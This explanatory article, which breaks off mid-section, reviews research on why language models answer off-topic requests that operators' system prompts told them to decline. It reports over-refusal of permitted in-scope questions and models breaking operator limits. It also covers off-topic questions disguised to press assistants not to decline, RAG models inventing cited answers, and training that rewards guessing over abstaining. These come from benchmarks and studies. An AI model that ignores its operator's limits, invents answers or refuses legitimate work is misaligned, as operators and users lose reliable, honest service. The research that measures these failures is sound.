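# Why language models answer when they have been told to decline

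## What it means to tell a model to decline

Companies that build chatbots on large language models often instruct the model to decline certain questions, and the model often answers them anyway. The company running the chatbot, called the operator, gives its instructions in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before anything the user types.

A bank's system prompt might tell its assistant to answer questions about balances, card activation and other everyday banking, and to answer anything else with one fixed sentence saying that it is sorry but can help only with banking. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested models with a prompt much like this one. A user might then ask the bank's assistant for a Python function that sorts a list of dates.

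If the model sends the fixed sentence and stops, it has done what the bank wanted. A response that withholds the requested answer is an abstention, and this one is a requested abstention because the prompt called for it. If the model writes the function instead, it has given an inapplicable answer, which is a substantive answer where the instructions called for abstention. The code may be flawless and the request was harmless, but the request was out of scope, meaning outside the limits the prompt set.

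Models also produce mixed responses, which give the fixed sentence and then the function. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, calls this partial abstention and places it on a scale between answering and declining. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that act through software tools, uses a stricter rule, under which a model that carries out the critical action while voicing doubts has not abstained. The stricter rule makes sense for the bank because the user gets the code either way. Under this rule, the mixed response contains a refusal, which is an explicit statement that the model will not do what the user asked, but it is not an abstention. A scorer that only searched for the apology would record it as a success.

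The wording of the operator's limit also matters. Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave discusses an operator whose prompt focuses on customer service for a software product. If a user asks a general coding question, Anthropic's view is that Claude can typically help, because the operator would probably want it to. The bank's prompt is different because it covers every request that isn't about banking. Still, a few answers are appropriate whatever the operator wrote. Under Anthropic's rules, a customer who reports a risk to someone's life should get basic safety information or a referral to the emergency services.

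### Kinds of abstention

The bank's rule limits the assistant's purpose. Operators set at least two other sorts of limit, and the same bank could use both.

A bank could give the model its fee schedule and tell it to answer only from that document, and to say so if the answer is not there. Suppose a customer asks what a transfer to Brazil costs, and the schedule does not mention Brazil. The question is about banking, and the model may have learned a good deal about typical transfer fees, but the correct response is that the document does not give the figure. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call such tasks closed-domain, meaning that the output should contain no information absent from the input.

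The bank could also open a museum and have the model play a teller from 1925. The limit is then what the character could know. If a visitor asks about contactless cards, a good response is puzzlement, because the teller has never heard of them.

All of these differ from the "I don't know" that a model may give without being told to. Wen and colleagues sort the usual grounds for abstaining into three: nobody could answer the query as it stands, the model is not confident enough of its answer, or answering would conflict with human values. The fee question falls partly under the first, which includes cases of insufficient context. None of the three applies to the request for a Python function, so the model's only reason to decline it is the operator's instruction.

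Refusing a harmful request is different from following a limit like the bank's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a scheme in which every instruction has a level of authority, with a small set of hard rules at the top that neither developers nor users can override, such as the rule against helping someone make a bomb. The bank's limit has less authority. The bank set it and can remove it at any time, and the request it excludes would be welcome in another product.

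A model that is good at one of these kinds of declining may not be good at the others, because each requires a different check. For the Python function, the model must compare the topic of the request with a list of permitted topics. For the transfer fee, it must search a document and find that it doesn't give the fee. For the teller, it must work out what a person in 1925 could have heard of. The right responses also differ, so a scorer built to detect apologies could miss the teller's bafflement.

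Older evidence also shows that the same instruction to decline can have quite different effects on different kinds of request. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) tested models of that period, including GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, on several kinds of request that a model should not simply go along with. Many of the models were already good at refusing unsafe requests. On requests that lacked necessary information, rested on a false premise or lay beyond the model's abilities, compliance ran as high as 30%. Adding a system prompt that told the models not to comply helped most with unsafe requests and with those that treated the model as a human being. On other kinds of request the results were mixed, and compliance occasionally rose. These models have long been superseded, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current ones.

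Researchers disagree about whether training a model to decline in one kind of case carries over to another. Wen and colleagues cite one group that argues the ability to decline is independent of the task, and another that found training for it generalised poorly across subject areas and models.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A model's response to the bank's prompt depends on how its developers trained it. They begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Given the bank's prompt and the request for a function, a model that has only been pretrained produces a likely continuation, which might be the function but could just as well be a second customer's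 question or more system prompt.

The next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to predict those responses. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 training prompts to tune GPT-3, a model from 2020. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that instruction tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, whereas an instruction in a prompt does not. Developers can train the model to decline at this stage by including examples of declining among the good responses.

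In preference training, people or another model judge which of several responses is best. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank outputs for about 33,000 prompts, trained a second model (the reward model) to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant so that its responses scored higher. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and needs no reward model. New human judgements are now optional. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open reward model for all its scores. The effect of preference training on abstention depends on whether the judge, human or otherwise, prefers the fixed sentence or the function.

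Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method under that name. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and only a correct result earns reward. The method suits mathematics problems, where the program can compare the model's answer with a known one, and instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses the same mix, with two sets of mathematics problems plus prompts with checkable constraints. A program could just as easily check whether the model replied with the bank's fixed sentence, since it would only need to compare two strings. But someone would first have to label which requests should get that sentence, and a set of mathematics problems has no such labels.

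In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that models learn in three stages after pretraining. They learn form from supervised fine-tuning, taste from preference training, and judgement from verifiable rewards. Developers vary the order and repeat stages, so this outline fits some models better than others.

### Scoring the decision

Measuring how well the bank's assistant keeps to its limits requires two sets of questions, one in scope and one out of scope. In-scope acceptance is the share of banking questions that the model does not refuse. Out-of-scope refusal is the share of other questions that it refuses. The false-refusal rate is the share of banking questions that it refuses, so 98% acceptance means 2% false refusal. Acceptance measures only whether the model answers, so a wrong explanation of how to activate a card still counts as acceptance.

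Neither rate means much alone. A model that answers everything has perfect acceptance, and one that sends the fixed sentence to everybody has perfect refusal. Lei and colleagues therefore combine the two in a harmonic mean. With A for in-scope acceptance and R for out-of-scope refusal,

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R).

Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, shows how the formula works. On the English version of the test, it accepted 99.52% of in-scope questions. It refused 25.47% of plainly off-topic questions and 1.62% of off-topic questions that the researchers had disguised as the assistant's proper business. The two refusal rates average 13.55%, so the score is 2 × 99.52 × 13.55 / (99.52 + 13.55), or 23.84 with rounding only at the end. A plain average of acceptance and refusal would have been about 57, even though the model accepted nearly seven in every eight requests it should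 have declined. The harmonic mean can never exceed twice the lower of the two rates, and it is zero for a model that never declines.

*AgentAbstain* uses pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, so that the model should act on one and abstain on the other. Its main score counts only pairs in which the model gets both right, so a model that always acts or always abstains scores zero. A model that chooses at random whether to act can expect to score at most 25%.

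### Sensitivity and bias

The harmonic mean, like any single score, cannot show which of the two rates is low. The model in the example answers most unrelated requests, such as writing Python. If its two rates were swapped, so that it accepted 13.55% of banking questions and refused 99.52% of the rest, it would turn away most of the bank's own customers, and the score would still be 23.84.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from a test of when a model should call a software tool. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's success rates on examples where it should call the tool and examples where it should not. Yet gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, often when it should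 not have.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception, pulls the two things apart. Sensitivity is how well a model tells two kinds of request apart. Bias is how far it leans towards one response whatever the request. For the bank, call it a hit when the model declines an out-of-scope request and a false alarm when it declines a banking question. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

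c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where d′ (read "d-prime") is sensitivity and c is bias. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. So an assistant that declines 90% of out-of-scope requests and 10% of banking questions has a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of 0. It separates the two kinds well and leans neither way.

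Suppose the assistant becomes more likely to answer but no better or worse at telling banking questions from out-of-scope requests. With d′ still at 2.56 and c raised to 1, it declines only about 61% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly refuses about 1% of banking questions. If c is lowered to −1, it declines about 99% of out-of-scope requests, but also 39% of banking questions. An operator who looked only at out-of-scope refusals would see a large improvement from c = 1 to c = −1, even though the model had become no better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

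The sign of c depends on which response one counts. Here, the counted response is declining, so a positive c means reluctance to decline. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) use the same convention for harmful requests in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, counting refusal of an unsafe request as a hit. Dong and colleagues count acting as the response, so their positive c means reluctance to act.

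The formulas give a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 1.6 for the Llama-3.1 figures on plainly off-topic questions. The model therefore has some ability to tell off-topic questions from in-scope ones but a strong tendency to answer both, which one would not guess from its score of 23.84. The estimate is fragile because the false-refusal rate of 0.48% represents only five of the 1,050 in-scope questions in English, and z magnifies small differences near 0% and 100%. At exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) applies the standard correction, adding half a case to the count and one to the total before computing each rate.

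The formulas also assume that the evidence for declining follows a normal curve of the same width for both kinds of request, which nobody has established for chatbots. And because d′ is calculated from the model's behavior, it can be low even when the model internally represents that sorting dates is not banking but writes the function anyway.

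## How often models answer questions they were told to decline

In 2025, some models answered almost none of the off-topic questions that their instructions told them to decline, while others answered more than nine in ten. An average across models is therefore of little use to an operator, so most of the figures below are for individual, named models. Most of those models date from 2024 or 2025. None is a flagship as of December 2026, and the rates are not estimates for the flagships.

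### Off-topic questions for 21 assistants

For *OffTopicEval*, Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including the bank's assistant, a travel booker, a human-resources helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt describes the assistant's job and lists what it may and may not do. It also gives rules for resisting manipulation, a fallback sentence for anything out of scope, and a few sample replies. Few operators write clearer prompts, so when a model in this test answers a question it should have declined, a vague instruction is unlikely to be the reason.

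GPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions for each assistant, and the researchers kept only those that all three annotators judged to be in scope. The out-of-scope questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as anatomy, law and physics. The researchers selected 3,351 short ones and asked every assistant the same set.

They then had Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, rewrite each exam question for each assistant so that it resembled the assistant's normal work and pressed the assistant not to decline. The researchers say a person can still easily recognise that the underlying question is off topic. Including translations into Chinese and Hindi, the 21 assistants received 211,113 of these disguised questions.

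The table gives the English results that Lei and colleagues report for eleven models, as percentages. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 |
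| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.71 | 94.22 | 18.21 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 |

Llama-3.3 70B answered three in ten of the plain questions and nearly all of the disguised ones. GPT-5 rarely answered the plain questions but answered more than a third of the disguised ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of both kinds and still accepted about 95% or more of the in-scope questions, so the weakness was not universal even in 2025. The paper's title, which has models "almost always" entering the wrong chat, fits Llama-3.3 on disguised questions but not Claude Opus 4.1.

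Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception, answering 92% of the plain questions but refusing 78% of the disguised ones. If disguises worked only by hiding the topic, the plain questions should have been easier to refuse. Perhaps the pressure not to decline made the disguised requests look like manipulation, which the system prompts told the assistant to resist. Lei and colleagues did not test that explanation.

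A model can also have a high refusal rate because it tends to refuse questions of any kind. GPT-4o mini refused 93% of the disguised off-topic questions, far more than GPT-5, but it also refused 35% of the in-scope questions, against 1% for GPT-5. GPT-5 was better at telling the two kinds of question apart, with a d′ (a measure of this ability) of about 2.7, against 1.8 for GPT-4o mini. It still answered more of the off-topic questions because it was more inclined to answer in general.

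The averages in the paper's prose are less reliable than its English tables. According to one passage, models failed to catch 12% of the plain questions, but according to another, they refused only about 64%. In the main English table, the twelve open models refused an average of 70% of plain questions and 26% of disguised ones. Some of the combined scores for Chinese and Hindi also don't match the stated formula. For Gemma-3 27B in Chinese, the formula gives about 45, but the printed score is 22.26. The refusal rates in those languages still suggest that the disguises often became less effective in translation. Qwen-3 235B refused 29% of disguised questions in English, 40% in Chinese and 62% in Hindi.

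### How much the written limit contributed

Lei and colleagues also tested five of the open models while building up their system prompts one section at a time, from the opening section alone to all eight. In the bank's prompt, the opening section only describes the assistant's job. The fourth lists forbidden behavior. The fifth covers manipulation and includes an instruction to discard off-topic requests, and the sixth contains the fallback sentence.

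With only the opening of the prompt, Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of plain off-topic questions. It refused 20% with three sections, then 33%, 73% and 85% as the fourth, fifth and sixth were added. Most of this model's refusals therefore depended on explicit orders to stay within the limits. Adding the sample replies and a closing summary lowered the rate to 71%, so a longer prompt did not always work better. Acceptance of in-scope questions fell only from 99.5% to 96.3% over the whole sequence.

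Mistral Small refused 89% of the plain questions but only 7% of the disguised ones when given just the opening of the prompt. With six sections, it refused 84% of the disguised questions. Llama-3.3 never refused more than 5% of them, however much of the prompt it had. Lei and colleagues also found that adding corrective prompts after the user's question improved the combined score of four of five open models in English.

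A few features of the test limit what its rates can show:

- The plain questions are exam questions with answer options, which few customers would put to a bank. A customer is more likely to ask about something close to the assistant's subject, such as tax.
- A small model screened each exam question against one randomly chosen assistant, although every assistant then received it. A nutrition question might therefore have passed the screen for the bank and gone on to a health assistant as well. This could have produced some wrong labels, but hardly enough to explain why Llama-3.3 and Claude Opus 4.1 differ by 91 points on disguised questions.
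- The disguise may have changed some questions. In one check, about 99% of the rewritten questions kept the same answer. In another, on the bank's questions, five models gave the same answer to both versions only 73% to 77% of the time. The question was off topic for a bank in either case.
- Lei and colleagues do not explain how they classed a reply that gives the fallback sentence and then answers anyway.

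A model with high scores can also still answer a request it was told to decline if the user is determined. Lei and colleagues show one conversation with GPT-5 and one with Claude Opus in which the model answered an off-topic coding request after a further transformation, whose details they withheld. These two examples show that such answers are possible, but not how often they happen.

### Whether reasoning weakens refusal

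Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. Lei and colleagues conclude that this makes models worse at refusing off-topic questions, probably because the reasoning lets a model justify accepting them. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that includes unanswerable questions, to raise a similar concern about reasoning models.

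The evidence in *OffTopicEval* comes from Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Here are the English refusal rates, as percentages, for the seven model sizes the paper tested both with and without reasoning.

| Qwen-3 size | Plain, no reasoning | Plain, reasoning | Disguised, no reasoning | Disguised, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 96.52 | 37.91 | 17.49 | 3.92 |
| 30B | 81.89 | 99.52 | 23.95 | 93.10 |
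| 14B | 98.64 | 60.54 | 16.35 | 5.40 |
| 8B | 98.96 | 47.69 | 45.95 | 5.91 |
| 4B | 59.57 | 92.14 | 9.10 | 49.07 |
| 1.7B | 18.53 | 2.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.6B | 36.69 | 9.94 | 2.20 | 3.35 |

With reasoning, five of the seven model sizes refused plain questions less often, while the 4B and 30B models refused them much more often. The paper's averages don't show this split, and they aren't directly comparable because the average without reasoning (74% on plain questions) includes the 235B model, which has no reasoning counterpart in the test. Across the seven sizes in the table, the average refusal rate with reasoning fell from 70% to 50% on plain questions and rose from 17% to 23% on disguised ones.

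The 4B and 30B models may have broken the pattern because Lei and colleagues tested them differently. According to the list of models at the end of the paper, they compared separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" releases with different weights at those two sizes. For each of the other five sizes, they ran the same weights in two modes. Those five are a cleaner test of reasoning, and all five got worse on plain questions.

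With reasoning on, the 32B model became much worse at telling questions about the bank's business from other questions. Its d′, which measures this ability, fell from about 3.6 to 1.2 on plain questions. A stronger tendency to answer cannot fully explain why the model answered more out-of-scope questions, because its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 96% to 93%.

The 4B and 30B results show that a reasoning model can still refuse well. The 30B "Thinking" release refused 93% of disguised questions, more than any other Qwen-3 model in the test, although it also refused 18% of in-scope questions. Its advantage over the "Instruct" release could come from the different training, the reasoning, or both. Switching on reasoning mode weakened refusal in five Qwen-3 models from 2025, but this finding does not extend to reasoning models in general.

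Larger models were not reliably better at declining either. Without reasoning, the 8B model refused 46% of disguised questions, compared with 29% for the 235B model, though the two smallest models did badly on all off-topic questions.

### After the model has answered once

All of these rates come from conversations that begin with the test question. Lei and colleagues also tested what happens after a model has already answered a question it should have declined. Using only the human-resources assistant, they gave five open models a disguised question that each had previously accepted, then asked another off-topic question in the same conversation after the model answered.

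Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plain questions when they came first, but only 53.0% after one lapse. On disguised questions, its refusal rate fell from 68.9% to 2.8%. The rate for Phi-4, a 15B model from Microsoft, fell from 88% to 59% on plain questions and from 67% to 8% on disguised ones. Qwen-3 30B's rates fell less, from 99.9% to 81% on plain questions and from 95% to 70% on disguised ones. Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small still refused nearly every plain question, but on disguised questions Gemma's rate fell from 74% to 23% and Mistral's from 93% to 29%.

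These drops are large, but the human-resources assistant may not be typical. Llama-3.3 refused 69% of that assistant's disguised questions at the start of a conversation, compared with 4% across all 21 assistants, so its refusal rate had unusually large room to drop. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of an earlier lapse from the effect of having any earlier turn.

Another experiment, with the bank's assistant, partly separates them by putting ordinary in-scope questions before the off-topic one. Refusals weakened in several models as the number of earlier questions grew, even though nobody had broken a rule, while Qwen-3 30B barely changed. The paper's text and figure caption conflict over which results belong to plain questions and which to disguised ones, so only the general direction of the results is usable.

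One explanation is that models continue the pattern already set in a conversation. Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested this in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* with 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They gave a model an instruction, such as to translate each question into Russian, then inserted up to 50 earlier replies in which the assistant appeared to have done something else, such as translating into French. The model then had to answer a new question.

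When instructions called for a full response, the models followed them 43% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 followed them 67% of the time, and its rate fell to half or less after 22 contrary replies. GPT-5.2 without reasoning followed them 57% of the time, and its rate fell to that level after 43 contrary replies. The rate for Hermes-4 70B, an open model from Nous Research, fell to that level after a single contrary reply.

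Reasoning helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it. GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92%, and Hermes-4 from 4% to 60%. Hermes-4 sometimes reasoned correctly that it should follow the instruction, then copied the earlier replies anyway. These results conflict with those for the five Qwen-3 models above, but the task was different. None of the instructions asked the model to decline anything, and they were in the user's message instead of a system prompt.

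Copying earlier turns probably doesn't fully explain the human-resources results. When Camassa and Shiller told models to give one fixed phrase whatever the question, Llama-3.3 70B complied 99% of the time on average, and 95% of the time after 50 contrary replies. In *OffTopicEval*, the same model's refusals of plain questions fell by almost half after one lapse into answering. Perhaps such a lapse is harder to undo because the model was already inclined to answer, though neither study tested this.

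### When the documents do not contain the answer

Many organisations build chatbots that answer from a collection of documents. The software searches the collection and puts the passages it finds into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined one such system before its public release. The United Nations International Computing Centre built it on Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, to answer questions about World Bank documents. The centre's specification requires the system to refuse out-of-scope questions. For comparison, the researchers ran the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the same retrieval software.

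The first set had 200 general trivia questions. Apertus refused 35.0% of them and GPT-5 refused 86.5%. The second set was harder and covered World Bank subjects. A model added false claims to real documents and drafted questions from those claims. The researchers then searched the whole collection in three ways and removed any question that the documents could answer. Apertus refused 22.6% of the remaining 496 questions and GPT-5 refused 72.2%.

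One trivia question was about the name of Richard Wilson's character in the British sitcom *One Foot in the Grave*. Apertus gave a mixed response, writing that the documents did not give the name and then inventing one. When asked about a livestock project in Nigeria that the collection does not cover, Apertus described a different Nigerian project and cited a document for it. Dandapani and colleagues consider this second kind of error more worrying for an institution, because a reader who sees the citation may assume the answer is sound.

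GPT-5's lead does not seem to come from refusing more readily in general, since both systems refused less than 5% of the questions that the documents could answer. Other models judged the responses. The judge for out-of-scope questions agreed with a human annotator on 70 of 80 responses, which is good enough for a gap of 50 points. The two judges for answerable questions agreed with the annotator on what counted as a refusal only about 65% of the time, so the false-refusal rates are much less certain. The study also covers only single questions, almost all in English.

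GPT-5 refused 98% of plain off-topic questions in *OffTopicEval* and 86.5% of the trivia questions here. The prompts, questions and scoring all differed, so the gap has no single obvious cause. An operator therefore cannot expect a model's refusal rate in one product to hold in another.

Models sometimes invent answers when they have not been told to decline. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) placed models in simulated office and customer-service tasks where someone asked a question that the model had no information to answer. GPT-4o invented an answer or otherwise ignored the missing information in 32% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 37% and Llama-3.3 70B in 50%. These figures describe how some older models behaved without an instruction to decline, so they do not measure disobedience.

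In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explicitly told models either to answer a question or to reply with a code stating why they could not. The researchers started with questions that leading models could answer from the supplied text, then had models edit the question or the text to introduce a flaw, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or an ambiguous name. The mildest edits left the question answerable, so that the test would also catch models that refuse too much.

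With one passage of text, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached a refusal accuracy of 73.0%. With ten passages, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. Refusal accuracy counts a refusal only if the model also gives the right code, so the models did not answer all the remaining questions. For example, some questions asked for more or less detail than a single passage could support. Models answered only 6% of these on average, but they gave the right code just 8% of the time. They mostly reported missing information instead, which would still have been an adequate refusal for a user.

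The share of flawed questions that models answered anyway is more useful to an operator. When a needed fact was missing, as with the transfer fee to Brazil, models answered 12% of the time with one passage and 57% with ten. For contradictions, the share rose from 12% to 44%, but for ambiguity, it fell from 50% to 32%. The one-passage and ten-passage sets used different source questions, so the number of passages may not explain all of the change. Still, a model that reliably reports missing information in one short document may not do so when it has ten to search.

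Extra reasoning hurt five Qwen-3 models but made almost no difference to Claude 4 Sonnet. Muhamed and colleagues allowed the model up to 4,096 additional reasoning tokens, and its refusal accuracy improved by less than one percentage point.

Models that rarely answered questions they should have refused tended to refuse too many answerable ones. With one passage, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.78. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered.

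## The case that training rewards answering

One explanation for why models answer when told to decline is that training gives them a habit of answering. Developers reward correct answers, give no reward for an honest "I don't know", and compare their models on tests that score responses the same way. When an operator's system prompt later tells the model to decline, those few sentences have to counteract a habit learned over thousands of training steps.

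### Why a guess never loses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues set out the scoring argument behind this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where p is 1 in 365. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

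In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten popular benchmarks score abstention. Nine gave it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses on a scale from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains made-up information.

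The calculation changes if errors cost something. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ. Answering then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

At λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is about 83% at λ = 5, 96% at λ = 25 and 99% at λ = 100. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a threshold t in the prompt and charge t/(1 − t) points for an error, which is the same rule written the other way round. (For a threshold of 75%, they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

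### From scores to habits

Benchmark scores matter, even though they don't change a model's weights, because developers use them to choose between versions of a model and because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often uses the same scoring rule as its reward.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem. One is correct and earns a reward of 1. Four are wrong and three say "I don't know", and these all earn 0, so the average reward is 1/8. A common form of this training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. It therefore strengthens the correct attempt and weakens each abstention as much as each error, so the model can learn to stop abstaining on problems it sometimes gets right. If all eight attempts had earned 0, the training would not have strengthened or weakened any of them, so this reward does not teach the model to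 abstain on problems it never gets right.

Preference training may add to the effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns that preference. A judge may also favour what the user asked for over what the operator wanted. Vempala, a co-author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said in a talk on the paper that post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error, and described the work as entirely theoretical.

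Kalai and colleagues consider models that are unsure of the answer, but the bank's assistant can be almost certain that its Python function works, so it would pass their threshold for answering. To cover the assistant, the argument must be extended to the chance that the prompt permits an answer at all. If an out-of-scope answer lost λ points, the same formula would apply to that chance. In a set of ordinary mathematics problems, the prompt always permits an answer, so a model scores no higher for checking whether it does. This extension is plausible, but it goes beyond what Kalai and colleagues argue, and most of the evidence below concerns uncertain answers rather than forbidden ones.

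### Telling models what an error costs

If models simply followed instructions about scoring, stating the penalty for a wrong answer would be enough to make them cautious. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this with 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Every prompt offered "I don't know" as a possible reply. All except a control version also gave the points for each outcome and told the model to maximise its expected reward. The penalty λ was 1, 5, 25 or 100.

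On GSM8K, abstention stayed near zero however high the penalty went. On MedQA, no model abstained in about 70,000 responses, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At λ = 25, a model with the lowest of those error rates would average 0.94 − 25 × 0.06 = −0.56 points per question, compared with 0 for replying "I don't know" to every question.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override this kind of training, but their GPQA results show some effect from prompting. GPT-4o abstained on 4.91% of these harder questions with no stated penalty and on 20.76% at λ = 100, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.56% to 10.94%. Both models still abstained far too rarely. Accuracy on GPQA ranged from 24% to 74% across the 11 models, so a model that needed to be 99% sure before answering should have abstained on a large share of the questions.

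Other evidence also suggests that models respond to a stated threshold, but weakly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of Kalai and colleagues' argument published in *Nature*, includes a case study of four frontier models. Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that the models in that study abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

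A model might fail this way because it ignores the penalty, or because it takes the penalty into account but is far too sure of its answers. Only the first is a failure to follow the instruction. Mohamadi and colleagues did not measure confidence across the whole test, so their abstention rates cannot show which explanation is right.

The study does give an example that seems to favour the first reading. On an ambiguous salary problem with a penalty of 5 points, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned that the safest reply was "I don't know", drafted that reply, and then gave 99,076.92 as its final answer. The study counts this as an error, but the figure is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, which is a natural way to read the problem. The example still shows a model abandoning an abstention it had just called safest, but it is a poor example of a reckless guess. It also shows why large penalties make a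 test sensitive to its answer key, since at λ = 100 one disputed answer marked wrong cancels a hundred correct ones.

### Changing the reward

Mohamadi and colleagues then changed the reward. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, is ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, except that the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error.

They first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles in which it had to work out which islanders were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. In every version of the experiment, the prompt required the model to reply "I don't know" if it was not confident. The versions differed mainly in the value of λ, though the λ = 0 version also needed slightly different training settings.

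With λ = 0, the trained model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Training had taught it to answer even though its prompt told it to abstain when unsure. With λ = 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. These models abstained on roughly 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, so they had learned something about which puzzles they could solve. With λ = 20, training collapsed and the model abstained on everything.

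This is the best evidence for the view, because the instruction stayed the same while the reward changed. A developer who rewards only correct answers can train a model to stop following an instruction to abstain.

The second experiment used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. These are its results, as percentages of all responses:

| Penalty λ in training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
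|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48 | 0.08 | 11.44 |
| 1 | 87.61 | 6.13 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 85.78 | 8.16 | 6.05 |
| 5 | 81.81 | 12.96 | 5.23 |
| 10 | 62.85 | 34.39 | 2.75 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 cut errors by almost half and reduced correct answers by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 5 to 10 cut errors by about 2.5 percentage points and reduced correct answers by 19. Mohamadi and colleagues found the same trade-off on medical questions, including a set they had not used in training.

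They also tried to train one model to adjust to whatever penalty its prompt stated. During training, they varied λ at random and included its value in the prompt. The resulting model abstained more when the prompt gave a higher penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty. The new reward had made it more cautious but not very responsive to the instruction. Operators need that responsiveness because the same model has to serve a bank that wants Python requests declined and a programming tutor that wants them answered.

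### Training a model not to say too little

Training on example responses can also make an instruction harder for a model to follow. In *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, Han (2026) trained three variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same tasks with the same procedure. The baseline learned from direct, proportionate answers, the second variant from answers that added context or related help to avoid giving too little, and the third from answers that gave only the minimum needed.

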